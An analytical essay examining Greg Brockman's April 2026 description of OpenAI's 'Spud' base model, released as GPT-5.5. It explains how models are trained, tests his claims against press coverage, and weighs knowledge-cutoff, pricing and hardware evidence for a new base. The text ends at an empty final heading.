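# Greg Brockman's April 2026 description of OpenAI's "Spud" base model, and how it held up

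## How OpenAI makes a model, and how Spud came to light

On 1 April 2026, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described an unreleased language model codenamed Spud in a podcast interview. He presented it as a new base model and expected it to solve harder problems and understand instructions and context better than OpenAI's models at the time. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

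A language model is a program that reads text and produces more of it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, and training is the process of setting them. OpenAI trains its models in stages, which Brockman described when the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him in an interview what Spud was. In Kantrowitz's transcript, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman lists pretraining, which produces a base model, then reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems, and finally a "last mile of behavior and usability".

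### From raw text to a finished model

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training then adjusts the weights slightly so that "chocolate" would get a higher probability next time. OpenAI later published an average of these probabilities, on a logarithmic scale, for its base models. The same small correction is repeated across the whole corpus. OpenAI reports using trillions of tokens of text to pretrain its gpt-oss models, whose weights it has made public. For GPT-5.5, it lists three kinds of training data: public material from the internet, material from partner companies, and text supplied by users, human trainers and researchers.

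Predicting the next token is a simple goal, but doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge. Grammar, facts about the world and the rules of programming languages all help determine which token comes next, so a model that predicts better has usually absorbed more of them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that learning to predict produces.

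The result is a base model, which is awkward to use because it continues the text it is given. If someone types "Write a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers," a likely continuation is a second exercise asking for the median, because lines like that often appear in exercise sheets. The model could also write a correct function and then continue with an invented forum reply criticising it. It has learned a lot about Python and averages, but its training so far hasn't taught it to treat the line as a request to fulfil.

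The finished model, given the same line, writes the function and stops. It probably also deals with the empty list, which would otherwise make the program divide by zero, and if it has access to a computer it can run the code before handing it over. All of that comes from post-training, the name for everything done to a base model after pretraining. (Brockman uses the word more narrowly in the interview, for the part that follows reinforcement learning.)

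OpenAI does much of this through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. For the averaging function, the scorer can be a few automatic tests, including one with an empty list. Attempts that crash on the empty list score badly, and over many such tasks the model learns to handle that case. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI began with mathematics and programming because answers in those subjects can be checked perfectly. It has since moved towards more open-ended tasks, where another AI can grade the work against a written rubric. Whether a poem is good is still much harder to score, and he said OpenAI had been less able to train for it as a result.

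The last stage concerns how the model behaves with people, such as how long its answers run, whether it asks before deleting a file, and how it interprets a vague instruction. Brockman conceded that OpenAI had neglected this behavior in coding. Its models did very well in programming competitions but had never been exposed to a real company's code, which is messier. From about the middle of 2025, he said, a team worked on the gaps by building practice environments in which the model does ordinary software engineering and gets interrupted in odd ways.

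In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. He adds a third element, the harness, which is the software around the model that feeds it files, runs its commands and returns the results. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, is a harness with a model inside. If a new version of Codex seems better than the old one, the improvement may therefore come from the base model, the post-training or the harness, and users can't easily tell which.

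Brockman said that the effects of the stages multiply, and that better pretraining makes every later step easier because a stronger base learns faster and makes fewer mistakes while practising. A hypothetical example shows why this is plausible. If a base model solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning has only one success to learn from, whereas a better base that solves it once in twenty would produce fifty successes in the same number of attempts. A new base can therefore matter a good deal even where the visible improvement seems to come from reinforcement learning.

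### One base, several releases

Pretraining is the step that companies repeat least often. Brockman said it is always a huge effort across much of OpenAI, and that he had spent most of the previous 18 months on it, working on the company's GPUs (the chips that do the computing) and supporting the teams that write the training software. He therefore knew the Spud project closely and had a large personal stake in it.

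Once a base model exists, though, it is a file of numbers, and its owner can copy it. Engineers can take the same base, give it more practice or practice on different tasks, adjust its manner, and release the result under a new name. A few months later they can do so again. Nothing obliges a company to save a new version number for a new base. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* lists GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4, all released within the year before GPT-5.5. It credits none of them with a fully retrained base, since its headline calls GPT-5.5 the first model to have one since GPT-4.5. (Brockman's own remarks are a little less tidy, since he put the jump in coding ability of December 2025 down largely to "better base models".)

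A single model can have two product names at once. The safety report that accompanied the release (OpenAI, 2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run in a setting that uses extra computing power to work in parallel while answering.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) estimates how fast models improve when their base models get no better at predicting text. It uses models whose weights anyone can download. Among those whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, roughly half the pace of progress would continue if base models stopped getting better at prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models such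 as OpenAI's, which have different budgets and methods. Even as a rough guide, it suggests that higher scores for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 would not alone prove that GPT-5.5 had a new base.

Brockman played down the single release. He said the first model built on Spud would be an early version, and that OpenAI would then do more of each later step on top of it.

### From the staff memo to the release

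The public first heard of Spud's progress a week before the interview. The Information reported that on 24 March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the company had completed the "initial development" of its next major model. Citing that report, The Decoder wrote in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud, and that Altman expected to have a "very strong model" in "a few weeks" that could "really accelerate the economy". He added that things were moving faster than many at the company had expected. When Kantrowitz raised the line about the economy with Brockman on 1 April, Brockman did not dispute it. He answered that Spud was a good model but that no single model was the point.

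Altman also told staff that day that he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to raise capital and build data centres. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, would take over safety, and Brockman would take over security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). He said OpenAI would also close Sora, its app for generating video.

Sora went to the top of Apple's App Store after its launch in September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January, Axios noted, downloads had dropped 45%. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day and its daily users had fallen to less than half their peak of about a million. The closure also ended a deal under which Disney was to license its characters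 and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Axios' source said no money had changed hands.

OpenAI attributed Sora's shutdown to computing power. A spokesperson told Engadget, for *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, that the company was focusing its work as demand for computing grew. The Wall Street Journal, as Tangermann relays in *Slopped Out*, reported that OpenAI was desperate to free up chips for coding and business products based on Spud, and that neither Sora's cost nor its copyright troubles drove the decision. That distinction between chips and cost seems too sharp, because video takes far more processing than text, so a large part of Sora's bill was presumably for the same scarce chips. Brockman also told Kantrowitz that Sora's models belong to a different technical line from the GPT series and that OpenAI could not pursue both. He named two priorities, a personal assistant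 and an AI that solves hard problems, and said the company lacked the computing power even for those.

DeepLearning.AI's article says that OpenAI moved Sora's chips over to run the new model before announcing Sora's closure. If pretraining was over by 24 March, little of that capacity went into the base model, and most went to post-training and serving users. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and website, three days after GPT-5.5 came out, and 24 September for the API, through which other companies' software uses a model.

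A week after the memo, on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. It reported revenue of $2 billion a month and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Most of the money came from three companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion, with $35 billion of it depending on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone.

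The interview with Brockman appeared the next day. He was speaking for a company courting investors and preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to check his forecast closely but hardly to dismiss it. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* (2026), wrote on 7 April that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to list in late 2026 or early 2027, and that for OpenAI "everything is riding" on Spud. She wrote that ChatGPT was losing consumers to Google's Gemini while Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI's sales to businesses.

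Competition from Anthropic had changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had won over many business customers, and OpenAI executives called its rise a "code red" and a "wake-up call", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*. Managers told staff to stop spending time on "side quests", Fortune (2026) reported, and the company began merging ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser into a single desktop "superapp". Brockman said on 1 April that "we are caught up" in coding, apart from some weakness in user interface design. A week earlier, The Decoder had judged that OpenAI's business products were still behind.

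GPT-5.5 came out on Thursday 23 April, 30 days after Altman's memo and 22 days after the interview, so "a few weeks" proved about right. Axios identified it as Spud and noted that Anthropic had launched its latest model a week earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced the model's release to paying subscribers of ChatGPT and Codex. Developers got access through the API a day later, on 24 April, because OpenAI wanted different safeguards in place for API use.

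Thirty days is a short time for everything that has to follow pretraining. OpenAI gathered comments from nearly 200 early-access partners before the release, and Axios reported that a group of employees at the chip maker Nvidia had tested the model for several weeks. These testers must have had a usable, post-trained version by around early April. Either OpenAI got through the first rounds of post-training very quickly or, as seems more likely, pretraining had ended some time before Altman told staff about it. The Information's looser phrase, "initial development", is consistent with the second explanation.

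GPT-5.4 had come out just six weeks before GPT-5.5 (Goldman, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, 2026), so it was less than three weeks old when Altman wrote his memo. OpenAI must have been pretraining Spud while still finishing and selling GPT-5.4.

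## What Brockman said about Spud

Brockman discussed Spud for a few minutes of a 75-minute episode of the Big Technology Podcast. Kantrowitz asked him what it was, what it would be able to do and whether ordinary users would notice, and later returned to the value of pretraining in general. He then published a lightly edited Q&A of the conversation. Readers can check its wording against a machine transcript of Kantrowitz's recording and a tidier transcript on the website Versolexis. Most of the edits only remove stumbles, but two matter.

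On the recording, the first question about Spud includes The Information's report that OpenAI had finished pretraining the model and that Altman had told staff to expect it in a few weeks. The published question omits both points. Brockman had a chance to correct the report but didn't, though he also didn't confirm it or repeat the timing.

The other edit changed his best-known line. In print, he expects "quantitatively, lots of shifts" and, qualitatively, new things that people will use AI for. When he spoke, he started with "qualitatively", broke off to mention the quantitative shifts, and then returned to the qualitative change. The editing made the pairing neater than it was in speech. He had set out to describe the qualitative change, and he explained only that one.

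### Seven claims

Brockman's plainest claim is that Spud is "a new base" and "a new pre-train", which is a factual claim about something that had already happened. A new pretraining run occupies a very large cluster of chips for weeks or months and produces a model that knows about more recent events than its predecessors. It may also lead to a change in price or speed that suggests a different model size. If GPT-5.5 resembled GPT-5.4 in all these respects, more training on an old base would be the likelier explanation. No single piece of this evidence is conclusive, because a company can train an old base on newer text and can charge what it likes. A new base also isn't necessarily a different size, since OpenAI could have pretrained a model no larger than the last one using better data or methods.

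He also said that "maybe two years worth of research" was coming to fruition in Spud. He probably meant that ideas OpenAI's researchers had worked on since about the spring of 2024 came together in one run, not that the training took two years. He didn't list those ideas, but later in the interview he said that in the past 24 months OpenAI had begun to weigh the cost of running a model alongside its raw ability. Outsiders can test his claim about the research only indirectly, by checking whether Spud predicts text better than extra computing power alone would explain. The figure of two years is too loose to check, since he qualified it with "I'd say it's like" and "maybe".

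Brockman expected Spud to solve "much harder problems" and to handle more open-ended ones over much longer periods. He did not distinguish these three abilities, but a model could improve at one without improving at the others. A mathematics olympiad question is hard, but it is short and has a definite answer. Reconciling a company's accounts for a year takes a long time, though few of the steps are difficult. Choosing a laboratory's next experiment is open-ended, since no one knows the right answer in advance.

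Brockman's example was a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time, gave it to an OpenAI model and had a solution 12 hours later. That was an earlier model, so the story illustrates the ambition but is not evidence about Spud. Better evidence would be success on tasks that every previous model had failed, and on tasks that take a skilled person many hours. Progress only on tasks whose answers a computer can check would leave the claim about open-ended problems unproven, because reinforcement learning already works best on checkable tasks.

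Brockman seems to have used "context" to mean the situation behind a request, because he complained about having to explain things to an AI that "doesn't quite get it". Engineers often use the word for the text inside the context window, the amount a model can take in at once. For example, a manager might attach last month's report on the Bristol office and write "same again for Leeds". A model that understands the request will keep the layout, find the new figures and leave out the table of warehouse stock if Leeds has no warehouse. A larger context window, or more skill at finding one sentence in a long document, would only partly support his claim about instructions and context. Stronger evidence would be people getting good results from shorter requests and needing fewer corrections afterwards. The claim would have failed if GPT-5.5 followed the wording of instructions more strictly but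 still missed the point.

Brockman then brought up "big model smell", which he described as something "people talk about". He said that much smarter models "bend to you much more" and that users can feel it. The phrase was already old by the field's standards. When faster versions replaced the original GPT-4, some users complained that they lacked this quality. OpenAI's researchers had described GPT-4.5 in similar terms, saying that better text prediction gave it more common sense and a better grasp of nuance, in ways they found hard to pin down. By using the phrase, Brockman was promising the kind of improvement that people associate with a big pretraining run.

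A "smell" is an impression, which makes it weak evidence. People who know they are using a new model may notice what they expect to notice, so blind comparisons are stronger evidence. Post-training can also create the same impression, because it also teaches models to interpret vague requests. If the model understood people better, that would confirm the forecast but wouldn't show that the base model was responsible.

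Brockman's claim that the model was "quantitatively" better is hard to refute without flat results, since nearly every new model scores higher than the last on something. He described the "qualitatively" different part more specifically, saying that people now hand over without much thought jobs for which "you'd never use AI" because it had been too frustrating. A steady fall in the error rate can cause this kind of abrupt change in use. If an assistant fills in expense claims correctly 70% of the time, somebody has to check every claim and it saves very little work. At 99%, that person may stop checking. Benchmarks can measure the fall in errors, but the change in use is visible only if users take up work they had previously given up on. If they went on using GPT-5.5 for the same jobs as GPT-5.4, with slightly better results, Brockman would have been wrong about this.

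He was also excited to see Spud raise both "the ceiling" and "the floor". The ceiling is the hardest thing a model can do, and the floor is how well it does everything else. The same five-point rise in an average score could come from solving a handful of previously impossible problems or from making fewer silly mistakes in everyday work, so testing the claim requires results broken down by type of task. If the gains were concentrated where GPT-5.4 was already strong, or if some ordinary tasks got worse, the floor would not have risen. Raising the floor is the bolder promise, since he said the model would be much more useful "for anything you want to do".

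Finally, Brockman called the coming release "an early version of what we have coming" and Spud "one step along the way". He said OpenAI would do more of every step, which includes pretraining. Later models that clearly beat GPT-5.5 would support his claim, whether they used Spud or another new base, while a long gap or a series of barely better successors would not. The claim is partly a hedge, because anyone can attribute a shortcoming of GPT-5.5 to its being an early version. But Brockman had also said what Spud itself would do, so it is fair to judge the first release against those predictions.

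### His qualifications

When asked what Spud was, Brockman first said it was a good model, "but I think that it's really not about any one model". Versolexis attributes the words "good model" to the interviewer. The published text attributes them to Brockman and is probably right, since the interviewer published it. Later in the same answer, Brockman said that for him it was never about any one release. This was more than modesty, since one base model can serve for several releases.

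Brockman qualified his description when Kantrowitz reminded him that GPT-5 had disappointed many people after a long build-up, and asked whether everyone would notice the next improvement or only people in certain occupations. Brockman expected "a similar story". He said some people would find the new model completely different from anything they had seen, while others would be using AI for things that "weren't necessarily intelligence-bottlenecked" and might not notice a more intelligent model there.

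A smarter model wouldn't improve many ordinary uses of ChatGPT. Someone who asks it to convert a recipe from cups to grams, for example, already gets the right answer. Even a smarter agent can't approve an invoice if the company hasn't given it a login, and Brockman mentioned credentials and audit trails among the things people still have to build around the models. He also expected a shortage of computing power. In a part of the interview that Versolexis transcribes, he said that within six months everyone would know the pain of an awesome model with "just no availability".

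Brockman thought people would feel the improvement eventually, but not immediately, because their idea of what AI can do changes slowly. He told of a friend who, after doctors said his cancer was terminal, used ChatGPT to research treatments and managed to get one. Brockman argued that nobody makes that kind of effort without already believing that the AI will help. One story from the company's president can't show how often such efforts succeed, but it is reasonable to think that people's expectations change slowly. That means reviews from the first few days would probably understate a real qualitative change. It also makes the forecast harder to refute, because a defender can always reply that an unimpressed user hasn't caught up yet.

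In these remarks, Brockman was in effect predicting large gains on work that had been too hard for AI and small gains on other work. That is more specific than "better at everything" and easier to test, but it is in tension with his promise about the floor. If models were already intelligent enough for some applications, a more intelligent base can't make the model much more useful "for anything", at least not at first.

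### Why a better base should help every later stage

Brockman explained the reasoning behind his forecast later, when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI still needed its biggest training runs. Kantrowitz suggested that if a model is good enough to learn from tasks in the world, much of the improvement could come from outside pretraining, and the giant data centres were built for pretraining. Brockman replied that this misses something, because a better base makes the later steps easier and every step "multiplies".

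An example with invented numbers shows why the word matters. Suppose a new base makes the finished model 1.5 times as good, and additional reinforcement learning makes it twice as good. Doing both would make the model 2.5 times as good as the original if the gains add, and 3 times as good if they multiply. If they multiply, the new base adds 0.5 with the old reinforcement learning and 1 with the new. So the more a company spends on the later stages, the more it gains from a better base, which is the reverse of what the sceptics suggest.

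Because the gains multiply, part of the total gain in the example exists only because OpenAI did both things, and there is no unique way to divide that part between them. There may therefore be no single correct figure for how much of GPT-5.5's improvement came from its base, even for someone inside the company with all the data. Multiplication also means that one weak stage holds back the rest, and OpenAI's earlier trouble with real companies' code looks like a case of this.

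Brockman said that over the previous two years OpenAI had come to see the size of a base model as a balance, and that "you don't necessarily go as big as you possibly could". A larger model costs more each time it runs, and it has to make a huge number of attempts during reinforcement learning and then answer hundreds of millions of people. If a bigger base succeeds three times as often and each attempt costs twice as much, the same budget buys 1.5 times as many successes to learn from. If each attempt costs four times as much, the budget buys only three quarters as many, and the smaller model is the better choice. Axios reported that at the launch of GPT-5.5, Brockman told reporters it was a "faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens" than GPT-5.4, although he had said nothing about speed when describing Spud.

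Brockman still saw a need for large training runs. Asked whether OpenAI needed Nvidia's chips if most of the work moved to running models, he said in the Versolexis transcript that training on a massive scale requires concentrating computing power on one problem, sometimes for "a particular massive pre-training run". Kantrowitz then asked whether people would ever decide that they had pretrained enough. Brockman thought that would happen only once humanity had solved all its problems. He conceded that for any one problem, such as preventive healthcare for everyone, some level of intelligence is probably enough, and a model twice as smart would add nothing.

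Brockman's claim that a better base learns faster is convincing, since a learner that succeeds more often has more to learn from. But he gave no measurement of how much faster, and "multiplies" may have been a figure of speech. He also had a reason to like the conclusion. His job was to scale up training, and minutes later he defended OpenAI's spending on data centres, describing computing power as a source of revenue and comparing it to hiring more salespeople.

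### How the press retold it

Some coverage stayed close to his words. Inshorts' *OpenAI teases new AI model 'Spud', to serve as base for ChatGPT* covers in a few sentences the two years of research, the new base, and the line about harder problems and better understanding. Other accounts claimed more than he had, mostly in similar ways.

*Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*, a mid-April issue of Kantrowitz's newsletter Big Technology, reported most of the forecast faithfully, including the new pretraining run, the harder problems and the better grasp of instructions and context. It quoted the passage on "big model smell" at length, but shortened the remark about shifts and new uses to say that Spud would be better "qualitatively" and "quantitatively". It also called Spud "a massive new base model", which Brockman had not said. The inference was understandable, because he had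 used "massive" for pretraining runs in general and had spoken of "big model smell", but he had defined the smell by how smart a model is and had warned against going as big as possible. The newsletter then grouped Spud with Mythos, which Anthropic had just declined to release publicly because of its hacking ability, in a class of larger models that would show how much there was left to gain from size. That is an interesting test of scaling, and Big Technology was openly wary of marketing, but Brockman had forecast what the model would do for its users. If Spud turned out to be only moderately large, the newsletter's description would be wrong, but that would not affect Brockman's forecast.

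Firstpost's *OpenAI teases Spud, a new ChatGPT model* (2026), published two days after the interview, asked in its headline whether Spud would be the first step into AGI. It also said OpenAI seemed to be preparing a model that "redefines its core architecture". Brockman had described something closer to the opposite, saying that OpenAI was dropping other designs to concentrate on its existing GPT line. The Hans India's *OpenAI's 'Spud' Model Could Mark a Major Leap Toward AGI* credited him with introducing the phrase "big model smell" and explained it as the feel of something brand new.

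Asked in the interview whether existing systems already qualified as artificial general intelligence (AGI), Brockman said that by his own definition he was "basically like 70-80% there". He wasn't talking about Spud. The press had some reason to connect the two, though, since he brought up AGI repeatedly and, as The Decoder reported in its article on Altman's memo, OpenAI was renaming its product organisation "AGI Deployment".

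The most serious distortion comes from Enterprise DNA (2026), a company that sells training in data and AI, which quotes Brockman as saying that Spud has a "big model feel" and is "not an incremental improvement". Neither phrase appears in his answers about Spud, in the published text or in either transcript, and the second conflicts with "one step along the way". Firstpost also has "big model feel", so some of these articles were probably drawing on one another or on a common source. Enterprise DNA added that OpenAI might call the model GPT-6 if the improvement over GPT-5.4 was large enough. A tracker page titled *GPT 6* still lists Brockman's quotation about Spud, now with "GPT-5.5" inserted in brackets. The real GPT-6 came out on 3 September under the name Astra, and Brockman said at its launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI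 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

These additions all fill in details that Brockman left out. In his answers about Spud, he gave no parameter count (the number of weights in the model), benchmark score, release date or product name. The claims that the model would be massive, would be GPT-6 or would come close to AGI came from other people, so judging GPT-5.5 by them does not test what Brockman said.

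### What an executive's forecast is worth

Brockman worked on the training runs, so he was in a good position to know about Spud, and by 1 April OpenAI very probably had early post-trained versions he could try. The interview is good evidence of what OpenAI intended and which improvements its leaders thought they were seeing, but much weaker evidence that those improvements were large.

Brockman's promise of "much harder problems" is weaker evidence than his statement that Spud was "a new pre-train." Suppose there is a 95% chance that an executive makes such a promise when the new model is excellent, and an 80% chance when it is only slightly better than the last. Someone who began with even odds between those possibilities should move to only about 54% in favor of "excellent" after hearing the promise. The numbers are made up, but the second one can't be low, because the president of an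 AI company would promote its next model on a podcast even if it were a minor update. The "new pre-train" statement is stronger evidence because many employees would have known if it was false, and a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to avoid a false statement of fact. If Brockman would have said it 90% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it wasn't, a listener who began at 50% should move to about 95%.

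Selection is harder to correct for. A company has usually dropped its failed runs before it talks about a model in public, and its president can choose which of the model's strengths to mention. Brockman may have seen tests in which Spud did no better than GPT-5.4, or did worse. He didn't have to mention them, and Kantrowitz didn't ask about any.

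## Signs that Spud was a new base model

Brockman's claim of a new base mattered because many people who follow the industry thought OpenAI had gone a long time without one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI chips and data centres, had said so the previous autumn. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the last "broadly deployed" new frontier model for which OpenAI had completed a successful full-scale pretraining run. If that is right, OpenAI's main models of the next year and a half, including GPT-5, were all further-trained versions of older work. They made the point in an article about Google's chips, on which Google had just trained Gemini 3, to show how hard pretraining is at the largest scale, and they named no source for it.

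OpenAI presented GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as its largest model so far and a step in scaling up pretraining, so a full-scale run certainly took place. But OpenAI released it only as a research preview, charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, and withdrew it from the API within months. The words "broadly deployed" exclude it, and "successful" may too. SemiAnalysis had therefore left open the possibility that OpenAI trained other base models in those 18 months without building a widely used product on them.

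GPT-5.5 came out 23 months after GPT-4o. That interval fits Brockman's "maybe two years worth of research" well, and may be where he got the figure.

SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, written the day after GPT-5.5's release, calls Spud OpenAI's first new scale-up in pretraining since "the failed GPT-4.5", and adds in brackets "sorry garlic doesn't count". Garlic was the codename of another OpenAI model. The Information reported in December 2025 that Mark Chen said OpenAI had solved key pretraining problems while developing Garlic, and had improved on the much larger base behind GPT-4.5. So there was at least one more pretraining effort between GPT-4.5 and Spud. SemiAnalysis presumably leaves Garlic out because it was smaller, which is reasonable when the subject is scale but not when counting new bases.

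### Whether OpenAI called it the first since GPT-4.5

The press made the stronger claim. On the day of release, The Next Web called GPT-5.5 OpenAI's "first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5". Six days later, AI News' *GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's most capable agentic AI model yet* (2026) repeated the description without the word "fully". The Next Web attributes many statements in its article to OpenAI, but not this one.

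OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't mention pretraining or a new base. The data and training section of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers text sources, filtering and reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention a new base either. Axios reported that Brockman called the model "a new class of intelligence" at the press briefing, but that could describe almost any release. Reporters may have heard the phrase about GPT-4.5 from someone at OpenAI, or they may have combined Brockman's interview with what the industry already believed.

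Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a narrower claim. He called Spud a new base on 1 April, and according to *GPT5.5 released*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he confirmed after the launch that GPT-5.5 was Spud. Together these statements mean that GPT-5.5 has a new base, but they don't identify the last earlier model to have one.

Some readers found even the first statement ambiguous, because Brockman's full sentence begins "I think of Spud as a new base". Someone might say that about an old base that had received an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps using as much computing as pretraining. But Brockman habitually talks this way. Elsewhere in Kantrowitz's transcript, he says "I think of this as a system" about OpenAI's planned automated researcher, and "I would think of it as" before listing Spud's improvements. Altman's staff memo, as The Decoder relayed it, also described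 Spud as having finished pretraining, which would be an odd thing to announce about an old base.

### The leap of December 2025

Brockman's own remarks cast doubt on the press's version. Kantrowitz asked him what had happened in December 2025, when programmers began to trust AI to write code for hours without supervision. Brockman said that new releases had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. For years he had tested models by asking for a website that had taken him months to build when he was learning to program. During 2025 it took about four hours and several prompts to get right, and in December a single prompt was enough. Asked how the models had improved so much, he said that "a lot of it is about the better base models" and called it "a little taste" of what was coming in 2026.

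OpenAI's new model that December was GPT-5.2. If Brockman meant his answer literally, GPT-5.2 had a better base than the models before it, and GPT-5.5 wasn't the first model since GPT-4.5 to have a new base.

Willison (2026), an independent software developer, also noticed the leap, writing in early January that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, where a small improvement suddenly made much harder coding problems solvable. This supports Brockman's description of the change but not his explanation. Two companies with separate base models made a similar leap within weeks of each other, so something both were doing, such as heavier reinforcement learning on real programming work, could account for much of it.

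Brockman may also have used "better base models" loosely, to include an older base model that OpenAI had trained further on newer or better-chosen text, a step called mid-training.

### Dating a base by what it knows

Outsiders can try to tell these possibilities apart by testing a model's recall of dated events. For example, they can ask it when each of many well-known people died, group the people by month of death, and plot the share of correct answers. The curve falls towards the end of the training data, but it also has earlier dips and bumps that depend on how much training text covers each period. Two products built on the same base should have similar curves even if they differ greatly in skill, because programming practice teaches a model little about when people died.

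Forum analysts who compared OpenAI's models this way found that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all do worse on deaths from late 2023, then recover for the first half of 2024. They inferred that all three use GPT-4o's base, later trained on newer text. GPT-5.2 has no dip in late 2023 but a much deeper one from about mid-2024 to mid-2025, although OpenAI says its knowledge extends to August 2025. The analysts concluded that GPT-5.2 probably had a different base from GPT-5.1, and that something had gone wrong when OpenAI added the newer text.

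The dates and prices that OpenAI lists for its models show breaks at the same two places.

| Model | Released | Stated end of knowledge | Price per million tokens, input / output | Context window, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 30 September 2024 | $1.25 / $10 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 31 August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 31 August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 400,000 |
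| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 31 August 2025 | $2.50 / $15 | 1,050,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1 December 2025 | $5 / $30 | 1,050,000 |

All of this is inference, and the part about GPT-5.2 is disputed. One forum participant objected that, according to leaks and general opinion, GPT-5.5 was the first new pretraining run of the series. Someone replied that OpenAI would surely have tried a new design on a smaller model before attempting one as big as Spud, and that by late 2025 it had enough newer chips to serve a model larger than GPT-4o, but admitted that each argument is weak on its own.

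The test has several flaws. A model that refuses to give an exact date scores the same as one that lacks the information. Less text exists about recent deaths than about older ones, so the curve falls before the training data end. A model may also have been trained on reports of a death in 2025 and still answer as though the person were alive, because it behaves as if the year were 2024. These problems affect the height of a curve more than its shape, but they could still produce a false difference between two models if OpenAI changed how readily its models decline to answer when uncertain.

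The test is more useful for GPT-5.5, because it helps test whether Spud was just GPT-4.5's base model with the reinforcement learning it lacked in 2025. One analyst read GPT-5.5's curve as showing that the main body of its training text runs to about the end of 2024. GPT-4.5 came out only two months after that, so its pretraining must have used older text. Mid-training could have added text from the missing months, but the curve shows no sign of a separate, later batch.

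Brockman's direct statement, the staff memo and the change in the model's knowledge make it very likely that GPT-5.5 was built on a new base model. GPT-5.2 probably was as well, though that is much less certain. If it was, The Next Web's description is wrong, but Brockman's remarks about Spud and about December are both true.

### The chips

None of this shows that Spud was large. The best physical evidence of its size is the hardware. OpenAI says in its announcement that it designed GPT-5.5 together with NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, and trained and served it on them. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives the location as Abilene, Texas, the main site of its Stargate data-centre programme.

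An NVL72 system is a rack of 72 GPUs, wired together closely enough to work almost as one machine. To run a language model, the GPUs must hold its weights in fast memory and exchange intermediate results for every token. Before these racks, the usual unit was a server with eight GPUs. A GB200 NVL72 rack has more than 13,000 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 640 gigabytes in an eight-GPU server with NVIDIA's H100 chips.

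A model with eight trillion weights, each stored in one byte, needs 8,000 gigabytes of memory. That is about three-fifths of the memory in a single rack, or 13 of the older servers, which would have to pass data over much slower links. The rest of the rack's memory can hold the data the model stores while processing each user's text. Large models can run on the old servers, but slowly and expensively.

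The same limit applies to reinforcement learning. Forum analysts think it held back GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could pretrain a model of that size in 2024 but didn't yet have the racks to train it with reinforcement learning or serve it cheaply. On this account, a big base model became a practical product only when enough NVL72 systems were running.

The new racks made a larger model practical, but they don't prove that OpenAI built one, because it had used them for earlier models too. NVIDIA says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on both GB200 racks and older Hopper chips such as the H100, and that it trained and served GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on GB200 racks. But "trained" may not include training the base model. If GPT-5.3-Codex shares GPT-5.2's base, as its price and dates suggest, then only its later training can have been entirely on GB200 racks.

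The claim that Spud was trained at Abilene is open to the same doubt. Altman said at an event on 11 March that OpenAI was training a model there that he hoped would be the best in the world. Pretraining had finished by 24 March, and probably some time earlier, so he may well have been describing reinforcement learning. In its post on GPT-5.5's launch, NVIDIA says that the first cluster of 100,000 GPUs built from GB200 racks completed "multiple large-scale training runs", and calls GPT-5.5 the product of that infrastructure "running at full strength". It doesn't say which runs were pretraining, so Spud's base could have been pretrained on older chips elsewhere.

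### Price and speed

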